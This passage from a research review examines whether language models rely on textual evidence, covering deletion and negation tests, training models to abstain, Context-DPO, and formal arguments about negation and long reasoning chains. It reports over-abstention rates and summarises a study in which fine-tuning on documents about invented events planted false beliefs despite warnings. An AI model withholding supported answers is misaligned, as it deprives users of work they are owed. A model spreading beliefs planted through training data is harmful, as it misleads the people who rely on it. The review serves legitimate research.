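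*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) more directly separates the information a probe can detect from the information that affects a model's output. The researchers split models' internal vectors into many features and ranked them by their importance to a probe and by their influence on the output. Removing features that ranked highly on both changed the output much more often than removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe. Much of what a probe detects may therefore have little effect on the model's behaviour.

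A developer could use the signal even if the model itself does not, by attaching a probe and blocking answers whenever it detects missing information. So far, this has worked less well than telling the model to abstain if necessary. In Kamiński and colleagues' tests on single questions, four models responded correctly 52% to 61% of the time with such a probe, compared with 58% to 66% with a one-line instruction to abstain.

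Likewise, in Chaturvedi and colleagues' experiments, a change in the embeddings after the rationale is deleted shows that the rationale had affected them, but not that this effect contributed to the answer. The negation researchers' method could test whether it did. They inserted the output of certain attention layers from the "indeed" prompt into the run on the "not" prompt, held the attention weights in the other layers fixed, and checked whether the preferred answer changed.

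For the story about Cotton, researchers could leave the text intact and block only the information flowing from the sentence about her company to the rest of the network. Holding the attention weights elsewhere at their original values would make it harder for the model to switch to a fallback, such as guessing from the wording of the question. If the score for "no" then dropped, that would mean the sentence had contributed to XLNet's original answer, even though the model also answers "no" when the sentence is deleted.

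## Training models to respond to deleted and reversed evidence

Models often detect internally that evidence is missing but answer anyway. One remedy is to train them on texts that lack the evidence and reward them for abstaining. This works well on new texts edited in the same way, but the model may have learned to recognise the edit rather than to use the evidence. Testing it on kinds of edit left out of training can help show which it has learned. If training on deletions has taught it to use the evidence, it should also do better on reversals.

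### Adding texts without the rationale

In intervention-based training, Chaturvedi and colleagues fine-tune BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet on several versions of each text together. For CoQA, the models are trained to give the original answer for the full story and for the story cut off after the rationale, and to answer "unknown" when the rationale is removed from the cut-off story. For HotpotQA, they train only on the full text and the text without the rationale. The deletions add 98,436 training examples for CoQA and 87,234 for HotpotQA. This raises the share of training texts for which "unknown" is correct from 1.26% to about a third for CoQA, and from zero to about half for HotpotQA.

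The table gives CoQA results in per cent, with arrows from original to intervention-based training:

| | Full story, exact match | Truncated story, abstentions | Rationale deleted, exact match | Generated sentence, abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 66.3 → 67.2 | 2.2 → 7.9 | 48.2 → 5.4 | 7.1 → 45.5 |
| BERT-large | 71.1 → 69.8 | 2.3 → 7.3 | 57.8 → 5.1 | 8.8 → 51.9 |
| RoBERTa-base | 70.8 → 71.6 | 2.6 → 5.2 | 51.1 → 5.3 | 14.3 → 92.1 |
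| RoBERTa-large | 77.7 → 76.9 | 2.7 → 4.0 | 55.7 → 5.0 | 22.2 → 93.7 |
| XLNet-base | 74.8 → 74.2 | 1.1 → 10.9 | 48.0 → 6.4 | 13.5 → 68.8 |
| XLNet-large | 78.9 → 75.8 | 2.6 → 10.7 | 44.3 → 5.5 | 26.2 → 73.9 |

After training, the models repeat the original answer for only 5% to 6% of CoQA questions when the evidence is deleted. On HotpotQA they do so for at most 0.5%, and they abstain on about 99%. Accuracy on intact texts hardly changes, except that XLNet-large loses about three points on each dataset.

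RoBERTa-large abstained on 95.3% of the shortened CoQA stories. When it did answer, it gave the original answer nearly 90% of the time, a higher success rate than on full stories. This suggests that many of those shortened stories still supported the answer, or at least made it easy to guess, so answering may not always have been a failure.

The main drawback is that models abstain too often on truncated stories, which still contain the rationale. XLNet-large abstains on 10.7% of them, up from 2.6%, but on only 5.1% of full stories. The training data may explain the difference, since "unknown" is correct about 1% of the time for full stories and about 48% of the time for stories that end early, with or without the rationale. An early ending is therefore a useful cue for abstaining, regardless of the story's content.

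### Did the models learn to spot the loose fragment?

Most of the shortened training texts end in a loose answer fragment, such as "park.", because Chaturvedi and colleagues had to put the deleted answer back. A model could learn to abstain whenever a text contains such a fragment. To test this, they used versions that were not used in training, in which a generated sentence replaces the fragment.

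BERT-base abstained on 93.1% of the CoQA texts in the version with fragments but only 45.5% in the version with generated sentences. These figures understate the difference, because 1,920 questions needed no fragment and have the same text in both versions. BERT-base abstained about 6,770 times in the version with fragments, so it must have abstained on at least 1,417 of those 1,920 texts, even if it abstained on every text with a fragment. It abstained about 2,840 times in the other version, which leaves at most 1,426 abstentions for the 4,329 texts with a generated sentence. It therefore abstained on at least 90% of the texts with a fragment and at most 33% of those with a generated sentence.

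BERT-base had learned to use the fragment as a cue, but not its only one, since it also abstained on most of the texts that never had a fragment. RoBERTa depended on the fragment much less, and both of its versions abstained on at least 88% of the texts with a generated sentence. Some of those sentences partly restore the support for the answer, but both models received the same sentences, so this can't explain why BERT did worse.

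On the version of HotpotQA with generated sentences, all six models abstained on 94% to 98% of the texts. Chaturvedi and colleagues take this as evidence that the models do not rely solely on superficial cues. However, abstaining was the correct response to every edited text in the HotpotQA training, whereas the CoQA training included truncated stories that still contained the answer. A HotpotQA model could therefore succeed by abstaining whenever a paragraph seems to be missing a sentence. Testing the models on paragraphs with only irrelevant sentences deleted would show whether they do this.

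### Rewarding a model for both answering and abstaining

Zhang and colleagues trained prompted models with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several replies to the same question and text, and each reply gets a reward:

| | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text is sufficient | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Text is insufficient | −1 | −1 | +1 |

An answer recalled from memory counts against the model when the text is insufficient, even if it is true. The method then compares each reward r with the others in its group and calculates an advantage,

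A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and replies with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model writes four replies to a sufficient text: two correct answers, one wrong answer and one abstention. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and −1, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.83. The advantages are therefore about 0.9 for each correct answer, −0.3 for the wrong answer and −1.5 for the abstention.

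The rewards also determine how confident a model should be that the text is sufficient before it answers. Let s be the probability that the text is sufficient, and p the probability that the model's answer is correct when the text is sufficient. The average reward is sp − (1 − s) for answering and (1 − s) − s for abstaining, so answering is better when s is greater than 2/(3 + p). For p = 0.8, the threshold is 53%. There would be no such threshold if the model were only rewarded for correct answers.

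The training data consists of about 2,000 examples from each of the sources used for PFaithBench's multi-passage and SQuAD pairs. Nobody checked these examples by hand. If they contain as many faulty rewrites as the checkers removed from the test data, the reward sometimes penalizes a model for giving a supported answer.

Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of combining the data. In the paired version, the training data includes a sufficient and an insufficient text for each question. In the two mismatched versions, all sufficient texts come from one source and all insufficient texts from the other. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B in per cent:

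| | Multi-passage, over-answering | Multi-passage, over-abstention | SQuAD, over-answering | SQuAD, over-abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 56.6 | 6.5 | 45.4 | 6.0 |
| Multi-passage texts sufficient, SQuAD texts insufficient | 63.4 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 61.7 |
| SQuAD texts sufficient, multi-passage texts insufficient | 3.3 | 95.6 | 83.2 | 1.1 |
| Paired texts | 18.1 | 10.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 |

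When trained on mismatched data, the model learned to recognise where a text came from. When all the insufficient training texts were multi-passage, it abstained on 95.6% of the sufficient multi-passage texts and answered none of them correctly. Training on paired texts raised its combined accuracy from 30.0% to 61.0% on the multi-passage questions and from 39.5% to 75.3% on SQuAD.

The shortcut was weaker in Qwen3-4B, whose combined accuracy on multi-passage questions rose from 32.9% to between 45% and 47% with mismatched data, and to 60.5% with paired data. The paired data also differs from the mismatched data in two ways, because each question appears with both sufficient and insufficient texts, and each source supplies both kinds. A test that used different questions for the sufficient and insufficient texts, but drew both kinds from both sources, would show whether the pairing itself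 matters.

### How many training texts should contain the answer?

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied the share of training texts that were sufficient. These are the averages for Llama-3.1-8B over the four sets of test pairs, in per cent:

| Sufficient texts in training | Over-answering | Over-abstention | Combined accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 48.7 | 8.7 | 33.4 |
| 0 | 5.1 | 74.4 | 0.0 |
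| 25 | 16.3 | 15.7 | 52.8 |
| 50 | 13.1 | 14.5 | 62.2 |
| 75 | 37.4 | 5.8 | 48.8 |
| 100 | 99.6 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

A model trained only on answerable questions almost stops abstaining, even though the prompt still includes an instruction to abstain when the text is insufficient. The six fine-tuned models were in this situation after their original training. An even mix of sufficient and insufficient texts worked best. It produced fewer errors of both kinds than training with 25% sufficient texts, so changing the proportion does more than trade one kind of error for the other. The pattern was similar when wrong answers to sufficient texts counted as much as abstentions.

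The training did little damage to other abilities, though the effect varied by model. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, Llama-3.1-8B scored 36.1% before paired training and 36.6% after, while Qwen3-4B fell from 34.9% to 31.0%.

The training included neither set of ConFiQA pairs. On the pairs that agree with the facts, paired training raised Llama-3.1-8B's combined accuracy from 45.1% to 76.0%. These texts come from a new source, but the edit is the same as the one used for SQuAD.

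The ConFiQA texts that contradict known facts are a better test of transfer, because no training text had altered facts. Llama-3.1-8B gave the altered answer for 29.6% of the sufficient texts before paired training and 47.0% after it. Its abstentions hardly changed, so it must have given fewer wrong answers. For Llama-3.2-3B, that share rose from 18.2% to 46.4%. For Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-1.7B, it rose by only about four and two percentage points, respectively.

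The Llama models' gains probably did not come from practice on insufficient texts. When trained on sufficient texts from SQuAD and insufficient ones from the multi-passage sets, Llama-3.1-8B gave the altered answer even more often, 52.7% of the time, but its over-answering on the same set rose to 85.2%. The reward for finding correct answers in a text seems to have made the model rely more on texts in general.

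### Training on withdrawn statements

Park and colleagues fine-tuned five models to answer correctly after a user withdraws a statement. They used LoRA, which leaves a model's original parameters fixed and trains a small number of added ones. Each dataset supplied 500 training examples, or 1,000 for the selection task. In half of the examples, the withdrawal changes the correct answer.

On the selection task, every model reached at least 98.8% when the answer should stay the same and 99.3% when it should change. But in the task's basic version, the candidate with the highest score is always the right choice after the withdrawal, so a model can learn to pick that candidate without working out what the withdrawn statement had supported.

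The other datasets show how far this learning carries over. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, after training on the same dataset and after training on the selection task alone:

| | Should stay, same dataset | Should stay, selection task | Should change, same dataset | Should change, selection task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | +36.1 | +6.0 | +2.3 | −3.6 |
| ProofWriter | +53.2 | +2.0 | +33.7 | +2.6 |
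| bAbI | +31.5 | +5.8 | +44.7 | +5.1 |

The transfer is small even though the edit is the same in every dataset. Some of the transfer may only be a stronger tendency to keep the first answer. Gemma-3-4B, for example, gained 23.4 points on FOLIO when the answer should stay the same but lost 12.4 when it should change. The gains on bAbI are more convincing because the models improved on average in both cases.

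Park and colleagues also blocked some of the models' attention to the original evidence and the first answer. This usually affected accuracy less after fine-tuning than before. The models may have learned regularities of the task that make the evidence less important, but the information could also have reached the output along paths the researchers did not block.

### Why deletion training did not help with negation

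Chaturvedi and colleagues repeated the negation experiment after intervention-based training and found no significant difference. This is unsurprising, because the training teaches a model when to say "unknown", while a negated text requires a different answer. If the training had taught the models to follow the meaning of the rationale more closely, we would expect some improvement on reversed rationales, so the deletion results are weaker evidence that it did.

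The researchers did not build a dataset for training on reversed texts, although that would be the natural next step. Fine-tuning needs far more examples than the 275 they rewrote for the test, and simply inserting "not" into more stories could have taught a model to react to how odd a text sounds instead of what it means.

Automating the rewriting can also introduce errors. In *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*, Rezaei and Blanco (2025) prompted Llama-2 and GPT-4 to add or remove negations in Wikipedia sentences and leave the rest unchanged. The models kept making further changes that preserved the original meaning. Rezaei and Blanco suspect that training for truthfulness made the models less likely to write false statements.

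In *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2020), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton asked crowd workers to turn positive film reviews negative, and vice versa, while changing as little as possible. They then trained classifiers on both versions. A word such as "horror" stays in the review when the verdict changes, so it no longer predicts the label. In principle, this removes shortcuts without anyone having to identify them first.

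Later studies were less encouraging. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) tried the approach on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Models trained on the augmented data did not generalise better than models trained on a similar amount of ordinary data. Joshi and He (2022) proposed that this happens because editors change only some of the features that could determine the label, so a model trained on their edits may learn to ignore the rest. For example, a classifier that has only seen people replace "great" with "terrible" may not learn that "I wanted my money back" is also negative. The variety of the edits may therefore matter as much as their number.

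### Training for negation

Some researchers have concentrated on words such as "not". In 2021, Hosseini and colleagues trained BERT with an unlikelihood objective, which penalises a model for giving a high probability to a wrong word. In "A beagle is not a type of ___", the penalty would apply to "dog". The model had mixed success in judging whether one sentence follows from another in pairs with added negations. According to figures in Rezaei and Blanco's 2025 study, it scored well above ordinary BERT on one set of pairs (74.5% against 52.7%), slightly above it on another (46.0% against 44.8%) and below it on a third (60.9% against 63.5%).

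Hosseini and colleagues also improved BERT's results on Kassner and Schütze's negated fill-in-the-blank sentences. But that test only checks that the model does not fill the blank with the original word. Rezaei and Blanco point out that a model could pass it by answering at random whenever a sentence contains a negation.

Rezaei and Blanco tried two other methods on CondaQA. The earlier one, from *Paraphrasing in Affirmative Terms Improves Negation Understanding* (2024), adds a paraphrase without a negation to the input, so an input containing "became completely uninhabited" also includes "became vacant". The language model T5 writes the paraphrases, and a second model, RoBERTa-large, learns to answer questions using them.

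For the later method, Rezaei and Blanco further pre-trained BERT and RoBERTa on Wikipedia before fine-tuning them on CondaQA. One pre-training task is to decide whether a sentence is the true continuation of the one before it or a false one, made by adding or removing a negation. For example, after "The computer screen stayed blank", the true continuation is "It didn't display any images" and the false one is "It displayed some images". The other task is to predict from a sentence whether the next one will contain a negation. The researchers used fixed rules to make the false continuations, and 96 of the 100 they inspected were correct reversals.

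The table gives RoBERTa-large's accuracy and group consistency (all four versions right) on CondaQA, in per cent.

| | Accuracy | All four versions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, 10 passes through the data | 54.1 | 13.6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, 18 passes | 64.9 | 29.6 |
| Negated sentence repeated in the input | 65.2 | 31.1 |
| Paraphrase without negation added | 67.1 | 31.4 |
| Trained with the paraphrase, tested without it | 62.8 | 26.3 |
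| Further pre-training on continuations | 68.0 | 34.0 |
| Further pre-training on both tasks | 68.3 | 34.8 |

The largest gain came from longer ordinary fine-tuning, not from anything specific to negation. Ravichander and colleagues had stopped after 10 passes, and the score on all four versions more than doubled when training continued to 18. Their published result for RoBERTa-large therefore exaggerated how badly a model of this kind handles negation, though people still do far better.

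The paraphrases contributed little. Rezaei and Blanco conclude that the benefit does not come from pointing the model to the relevant sentence. The accuracy figures support this, but on all four versions, repeating the negated sentence unchanged works nearly as well as adding a paraphrase (31.1% against 31.4%). When the paraphrase is missing at test time, the model does worse than if it had never trained with paraphrases. The method makes the input easier to read without teaching the model to process negation. Only 64 of the 100 paraphrases the researchers checked kept the original meaning.

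Further pre-training changes the model itself, and its effect extends beyond the words in the training data. The rules add and remove only "not", "n't" and "never", while CondaQA includes over 200 negating expressions. However, all the models were later fine-tuned on CondaQA, so they were trained on those expressions too.

The size of a gain can be misleading for smaller models. Further pre-training on continuations raised RoBERTa-base's accuracy from 48.2% to 57.3%, and the share of questions it answered correctly on all four versions from 2.4% to 17.6%. But always answering "no" scores 47.8% and 1.4% on these measures, so the model had learned almost nothing from ordinary fine-tuning. The further pre-training may mainly have helped it learn the task at all. BERT-base's accuracy rose from 45.4% to 47.8%, only matching the score for always answering "no".

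The pre-training can also make a model worse at recalling facts. In one test using facts from Wikipedia, RoBERTa-large's score fell from 15.5% to 3.7% after pre-training on both tasks, which gave the best CondaQA results, but stayed at 15.5% after pre-training on continuations alone.

### Preferring the text to memory

Context-DPO, a training method that Bi and colleagues introduced with ConFiQA, addresses a different cause of failure, in which a model answers from memory despite an altered text. Each training example x consists of a question and an altered text, with two possible replies. For the question about the head of state of Bobby Moore's country, the reasoning in the faithful reply f is based on the text and leads to Željko Komšić, while the reasoning in the stubborn reply g is based on real facts and leads to Charles III.

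The training lowers this loss, averaged over the examples:

L = −log σ(β log[π(f|x) / π₀(f|x)] − β log[π(g|x) / π₀(g|x)]).

Here π is the probability the model in training gives a reply, π₀ is the probability the original model gives it, σ is the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and β controls how strongly the loss responds to changes in these probabilities. When training starts, π and π₀ are equal, so both logarithms inside the brackets are 0 and L is log 2, or 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the faithful reply and halves that of the stubborn one. The bracket becomes 0.1 × log 4 = 0.14, and L falls to 0.63. Because the loss depends only on how the two probabilities change relative to each other, a model can lower it by making the stubborn reply less likely without making the faithful one more likely.

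The table shows the percentage of the time models gave the altered answer, with arrows pointing from the figure before training to the figure after. The second column shows results for ordinary fine-tuning on the faithful replies alone.

| | One fact altered | One fact altered, ordinary fine-tuning | All facts in a chain altered | Natural Questions, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 61.5 → 92.3 | 61.5 → 63.2 | 38.8 → 52.7 | 50.8 → 88.9 |
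| Llama-3-8B | 35.8 → 69.7 | 35.8 → 36.9 | 21.7 → 48.9 | 60.7 → 98.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 39.3 → 78.6 | 39.3 → 39.4 | 14.1 → 46.7 | 54.5 → 94.7 |
| Qwen2-7B | 24.0 → 74.3 | 24.0 → 24.8 | 10.0 → 54.9 | 54.8 → 92.5 |

Bi and colleagues conclude that a model has to compare a good reply with a bad one to learn this behaviour. Context-DPO, which trains on such comparisons, beat ordinary fine-tuning by a wide margin, but fine-tuning changed the models so little that its settings may have been too weak for a fair comparison. Prompting is a stronger alternative. When all the facts in a chain were altered, Llama-2-7B gave the altered answer in 50.7% of cases with a prompt that presents the passage as someone's opinion, two percentage points less than with Context-DPO.

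The Natural Questions texts come from a new source, but they are also edited by swapping a name. The scoring is looser, because a reply can count even if it also mentions the original answer. Before training, at least 30% of Llama-3-8B's replies must have contained both answers.

A test with MQuAKE, a dataset of questions about changed facts, differs more from the training because it has no passage and the prompt states the changed facts as instructions. With one worked example in the prompt, the four models' accuracy was 54–67% before training and 71–74% after it. The models had therefore learned something more general than copying names from a passage.

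Bi and colleagues did not test whether models trained with Context-DPO still abstain when a passage lacks the answer. All their training passages contain an answer. Zhang and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B only on texts that contained enough information to answer the question, and it then answered almost every question. Context-DPO uses a different objective and may not have this effect, but a developer would need to check before using it with real documents.

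### When training on a denial creates the belief

Training on altered texts could also change how a model answers questions when it is given no text. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models on documents about invented events, such as the singer Ed Sheeran winning the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. The documents included repeated warnings that the stories were false, but the models still answered a broad range of questions as if Sheeran had won.

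*Negation Neglect* reports that Qwen3.5-397B-A17B's average rate of belief in the invented claims rose from 2.5% to 88.6%. The models recognised the claims as false when they read the same documents in a prompt, so they could understand the warnings. According to the news report *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, stating who really won the race lowered the average rate of belief only to 39.9%. The trained models also used the false claim in their reasoning. When asked who would win a race between Sheeran and someone who runs 100 metres in 12 seconds, they chose Sheeran by a wide margin.

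Fine-tuning on a document usually rewards a model for predicting every word in the document, including the words that describe Sheeran's victory. This could strengthen the association between Sheeran and the gold medal even if another sentence denies that he won. If so, adding negated documents to the training data is a poor way to teach a model what "not" means. Intervention-based training and Context-DPO are less prone to this problem because they reward the model for how it answers a question about a text, not for predicting the text itself.

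The risk for Context-DPO is still worth testing, since its faithful replies contain false statements about real people. Bi and colleagues found that scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, changed by about two points at most, but TruthfulQA has no questions about the facts they altered. A more direct test would be to ask the trained models, without a passage, which country Bobby Moore was a citizen of.

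### Does the gain carry over to other edits?

The methods used different models and tests, so the size of their gains is hard to compare. The table instead sets the edit each method trained on against the most different one in its tests:

| Training | Edit in training | Different edit or task in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention-based training | Rationale deleted | Rationale reversed | No significant change |
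| Paired texts with rewards | Key information removed | Known facts altered | Altered answers up 17 and 28 points for two Llama models, 2 and 4 for two Qwen models |
| Selection task | Priority withdrawn | Premise or report withdrawn in another dataset | Average changes from −4 to +6 points |
| Further pre-training | "Not", "n't" or "never" added or removed | CondaQA's edits, after fine-tuning on them | RoBERTa-large up 5 points on all four versions |
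| Context-DPO | Names swapped in a passage | Changed facts given as instructions | Up 5 to 21 points |

Training on one kind of edit mostly improves a model's responses to that kind. The clearest gains elsewhere, from the Llama models in PFaithBench and from Context-DPO, were on tests where the model had to take an answer from its input instead of from memory. Both kinds of training had rewarded this. There is much less evidence that training a model to abstain helps it notice reversed evidence, or that training it to follow altered facts helps it notice missing evidence.

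The agent that Meng and colleagues trained with PCCC-RL is an exception. It did 3 to 12 points better than their ordinary baseline on all six kinds of edit. Its training used none of these edits, so it could not learn their telltale signs, whereas BERT-base could learn those of the loose fragments.

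## Mathematical arguments that language models must fail

Asher and Bhar, who worked on the deletion and negation experiments, argue that some errors would remain however much a model is trained. Asher, Bhar and colleagues (2023) argued in *Limits for learning with Language Models* that models that distribute probability over strings of words cannot fully learn the meaning of "every". Asher and Bhar (2024) then set out a proof, in *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them*, that all such models must treat negation incoherently. Both arguments concern a model's probabilities rather than its answers, which are what deletion and negation tests examine.

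### A sentence and its negation

Suppose that after the opening of a story, a model gives the continuation "Cotton was white" a probability of 0.3 and "Cotton was not white" 0.1. The other 0.6 goes to other continuations, such as "Cotton lived in a barn". Cotton either was white or was not, so the two probabilities should add up to 1, but they add up to 0.4. The total is below 1 whenever any other continuation has a probability above zero. Asher and Bhar call this a strong hallucination, meaning that the model's probabilities differ significantly from those of any coherent view of the facts.

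They add that such a model would accept bets it is certain to lose. If it treated 0.3 and 0.1 as fair prices, it would sell one ticket for 30 cents that pays 1 euro if Cotton was white, and another for 10 cents that pays 1 euro if she was not. It would collect 40 cents and owe 1 euro either way.

The argument treats the probability of a string as a degree of belief in what the string means. In *Are language models rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) point out that the two are different. "Cotton was white" may get only 0.3 because the story could continue in many other ways, not because Cotton's colour is in doubt. To measure how strongly a model believes p, they ask it whether p is true and divide the probability of assent by the combined probability of assent and dissent. Rescaling the probabilities of the two strings in the same way gives 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 and 0.1/0.4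 = 0.25, which add up to 1, so the model would break even on the two tickets at those prices.

Rescaling removes this part of the problem but does not make a model's answers to separate questions coherent. A model could still answer yes with a strength of 0.75 to "Was Cotton white?" and 0.6 to "Was Cotton not white?", and only experiments can show whether it does.

Negation tests only compare answers, so they require even less than rescaling. If rewriting the story changed the two probabilities to 0.1 and 0.3, the model would switch to the right answer even with the total still at 0.4. The proof also applies equally to every model, so it cannot explain why RoBERTa-large changed its reply much more often than BERT-base.

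In a deletion test, the probabilities of "yes" and "no" can correctly total less than 1, because most of the probability should go to "unknown". A model that gives "yes" 0.03, "no" 0.01 and "unknown" 0.96 is right to abstain. Rescaling "yes" and "no" to sum to 1 would give "yes" 0.75, which measures the model's preference if it had to choose between the two rather than how well the text supports "yes".

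### Logical truths

Asher and Bhar also consider sentences that are true whatever the facts, such as "It is not the case that Cotton was both white and not white". Such a sentence can be made from any statement, and a coherent view gives each one a probability of 1. A model whose probabilities over all strings add up to 1 cannot do this.

Rescaling each sentence's probability against that of its negation also removes most of this problem. If the sentence about Cotton gets 0.00999 and its negation gets 0.00001, the rescaled value is 0.999. The value never reaches exactly 1, because the exponential formula that turns scores into probabilities never gives the negation a probability of 0. But the remaining error can be tiny, and a strong hallucination by definition requires a significant difference.

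Equivalent sentences are a bigger difficulty. They should get the same probability, but rescaling does not force a model to treat "Was the car red?" and "Was there a red car?" alike, as condition (2) of the definition of semantic faithfulness requires. The proof gives a reason not to assume that models meet this condition, and the experiments with reworded questions show how often they violate it.

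Asher and Bhar's own test of equivalent sentences is weak. In their printed conversation, they offered ChatGPT a choice between $10 if the weather was not humid, which had a probability of 0.6, and $20 if it was humid. ChatGPT chose the $20 bet, which is worth $8 on average, compared with $6 for the other. They then suggested that "not humid" is logically equivalent to "dry and sunny", and ChatGPT agreed. But a dry day can be cloudy, so ChatGPT accepted a false equivalence rather than missing a true one.

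### Do errors build up along a chain of reasoning?

Asher and Bhar also argue that a model is certain to make a logical error if its chain of reasoning is long enough, because each step has a probability slightly below 1 and the probability of the whole chain is the product of these. At 99% per step, the product is 37% for 100 steps and 0.004% for 1,000.

A low probability for one exact chain does not mean an error is likely, since other wordings and lines of reasoning may also be valid. If the model always picks the likeliest continuation, and each valid step has a probability of 0.99, it takes the valid step every time, however long the chain. The falling probability of the whole chain therefore does not support Asher and Bhar's inference that an irrelevant continuation must eventually become likelier than the valid one.

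A model that samples from its probabilities would eventually make a mistake if the risk per step stayed at 1%. If the risk started at 1% and halved with each step, a chain of any length would have at least a 98% chance of containing no mistakes. The argument also depends on nobody, including the model, correcting a mistake.

This proof seems to have no published rebuttal, but *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) replies to a similar argument by the AI researcher Yann LeCun. He reasoned that if each token has a probability e of being wrong, a text of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. The paper distinguishes tokens by how much they depend on distant parts of the text, and cites a finding that only about 9% depend on them strongly. If only those tokens could be wrong, each with a probability of 1%, a text of 1,000 tokens would be correct 40% of the time, compared with 0.004% if every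 token carried that risk.

In experiments, accuracy does fall as tasks get longer. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), even models that did very well on tasks of 100 turns became less accurate per turn on longer tasks, although larger models lasted longer on complex turns. *LEAD* (2026) reports a rapid decline over long sequences of simple steps and concludes that splitting up the task is necessary for stable results. *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) presents a theorem that a model's advantage over chance decays exponentially along a chain of reasoning, but the theorem assumes a loss at every step instead of deriving it.

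A much longer chain held up in November 2026, with a computer checking the steps. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can verify mathematical arguments (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Several independent proof checkers accepted it, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

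Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compiled without error. If each file independently had a 1-in-10,000 chance of containing an uncorrected error, the chance of an error-free proof would be about 1 in 40 million. But Lean rejects invalid steps, so any mistakes had to be fixed before the proof could pass.

The Riemann proof therefore shows that the limit claimed for a model's unchecked output does not apply to a model working with a reliable checker, but it does not refute the claim itself. Question answering has no equivalent of Lean, because deciding whether a story supports an answer takes the ability that researchers want to test. Most answers in deletion and negation tests are only a few words long, though, so errors that build up over a chain matter mainly when a model reasons at length before answering.

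### Negation as an operation

A transformer treats "not" as a token like any other and mixes its vector with those of the other tokens. Asher and Bhar propose treating negation as an operation on the model's output. The model gives a probability p to a sentence without "not", and a rule gives 1 − p to its negation. In their example, the model gives 0.8 to Paris as the capital of France, 0.15 to Toulouse and 0.05 to Marseille. The rule gives 0.2 to "The capital of France is not Paris", 0.85 to the same sentence about Toulouse and 0.95 to the one about Marseille. These values add up to 2, which is acceptable because the probabilities of the three negated sentences don't have to total 1.

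The rule's result depends on the probability it starts from. In the Cotton example, it would turn 0.3 for "white" into 0.7 for "not white", although the model's odds were three to one in favor of "white". It gives a sensible result, 0.25, only after the 0.3 is rescaled to 0.75.

Asher and Bhar first tried the rule on yes/no questions about one-sentence contexts such as "There was no red car". After ordinary fine-tuning for question answering, the large versions of BERT and RoBERTa answered every question correctly without the rule, so the supposedly unavoidable incoherence did not stop them. The small versions mostly answered "no" to everything. Asher and Bhar suggest that choosing between only "yes" and "no" comes close to logical negation. They report that the rule matched the large models' results and helped the small models, but they give no scores.

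The next test used fill-in prompts such as "A teacher is not most likely teaching at a ___". The table counts how often a model gave the same word with and without the "not":

| | Prompts | Pre-training only | Fine-tuned on CoQA | With the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, small set | 51 | 32 | 10 | 0 |
| BERT-large, small set | 51 | 30 | 17 | 0 |
| RoBERTa-large, large set | 2,926 | 1,038 | 743 | 0 |
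| BERT-large, large set | 2,926 | 970 | 814 | 0 |

The rule is guaranteed to score 0 because it can never repeat the model's top word for the prompt without "not". It takes the five most likely words for that prompt and picks the least likely of them. Always picking the second most likely word would also score 0. With the rule, 162 of BERT-large's completions on the large set made no sense.

The most informative test was on inference, where a model judges whether a hypothesis follows from a context. The hypothesis, the context or both may contain a negation. Asher and Bhar used modified versions of the RTE and SNLI datasets. The table gives accuracy in per cent. In the last column, the rule starts from human judgments, rather than the model's, about the sentences without negation.

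| | Llama-2-7B alone | Llama-2-7B with the rule | Human judgments with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE, prompted | 71 | 80 | 94 |
| SNLI, prompted | 43 | 72 | 96 |
| SNLI, fine-tuned without negation | 46 | 73 | 96 |

These are real gains, although the largest is a relative improvement of 67%, not the 91% mentioned in the paper's introduction. The baseline was weak, since the prompted model was right only 11% to 12% of the time on SNLI when the context was negated, well below random guessing among three labels. The rule also relied on people to mark which part of a context the negation covers. In "a man with blue shoes was not sleeping", the negation covers the sleeping but not the shoes. When the rule assumed that negation always covers the whole context, its accuracy on RTE with human judgments fell from 94% to 85%.

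The rule would help little with the negation interventions on CoQA, since most of the rewrites reverse the answer through different wording and contain no "not" for the rule to apply to. The rule could do harm after a deletion. If a model gave "yes" a probability of 0.03 because the text no longer settled the question, the rule would give "no" a probability of 0.97.

Seo and colleagues accept the explanation that models treat negation more as a single token than as a logical operator, but they do not test the proof. Evidence that some models build an internal representation of "not Y" suggests this explanation is too simple.

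### Can a language model learn "every"?

Asher and colleagues consider the sentence "Every object is blue" and an endless list that gives the colour of one object after another. They classify such sentences by the Borel hierarchy, which ranks sets of endless lists by complexity. The lowest level contains sentences that a finite part of the list always settles, such as "The first ten objects are blue". "Every object is blue" is one level higher, because a single red object refutes it but no finite part of the list can confirm it.

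According to the theorem, a language model can learn properties at the bottom level but none above it. Entailment would be one of the properties it cannot learn, since entailment depends on all of the infinitely many situations in which the text is true.

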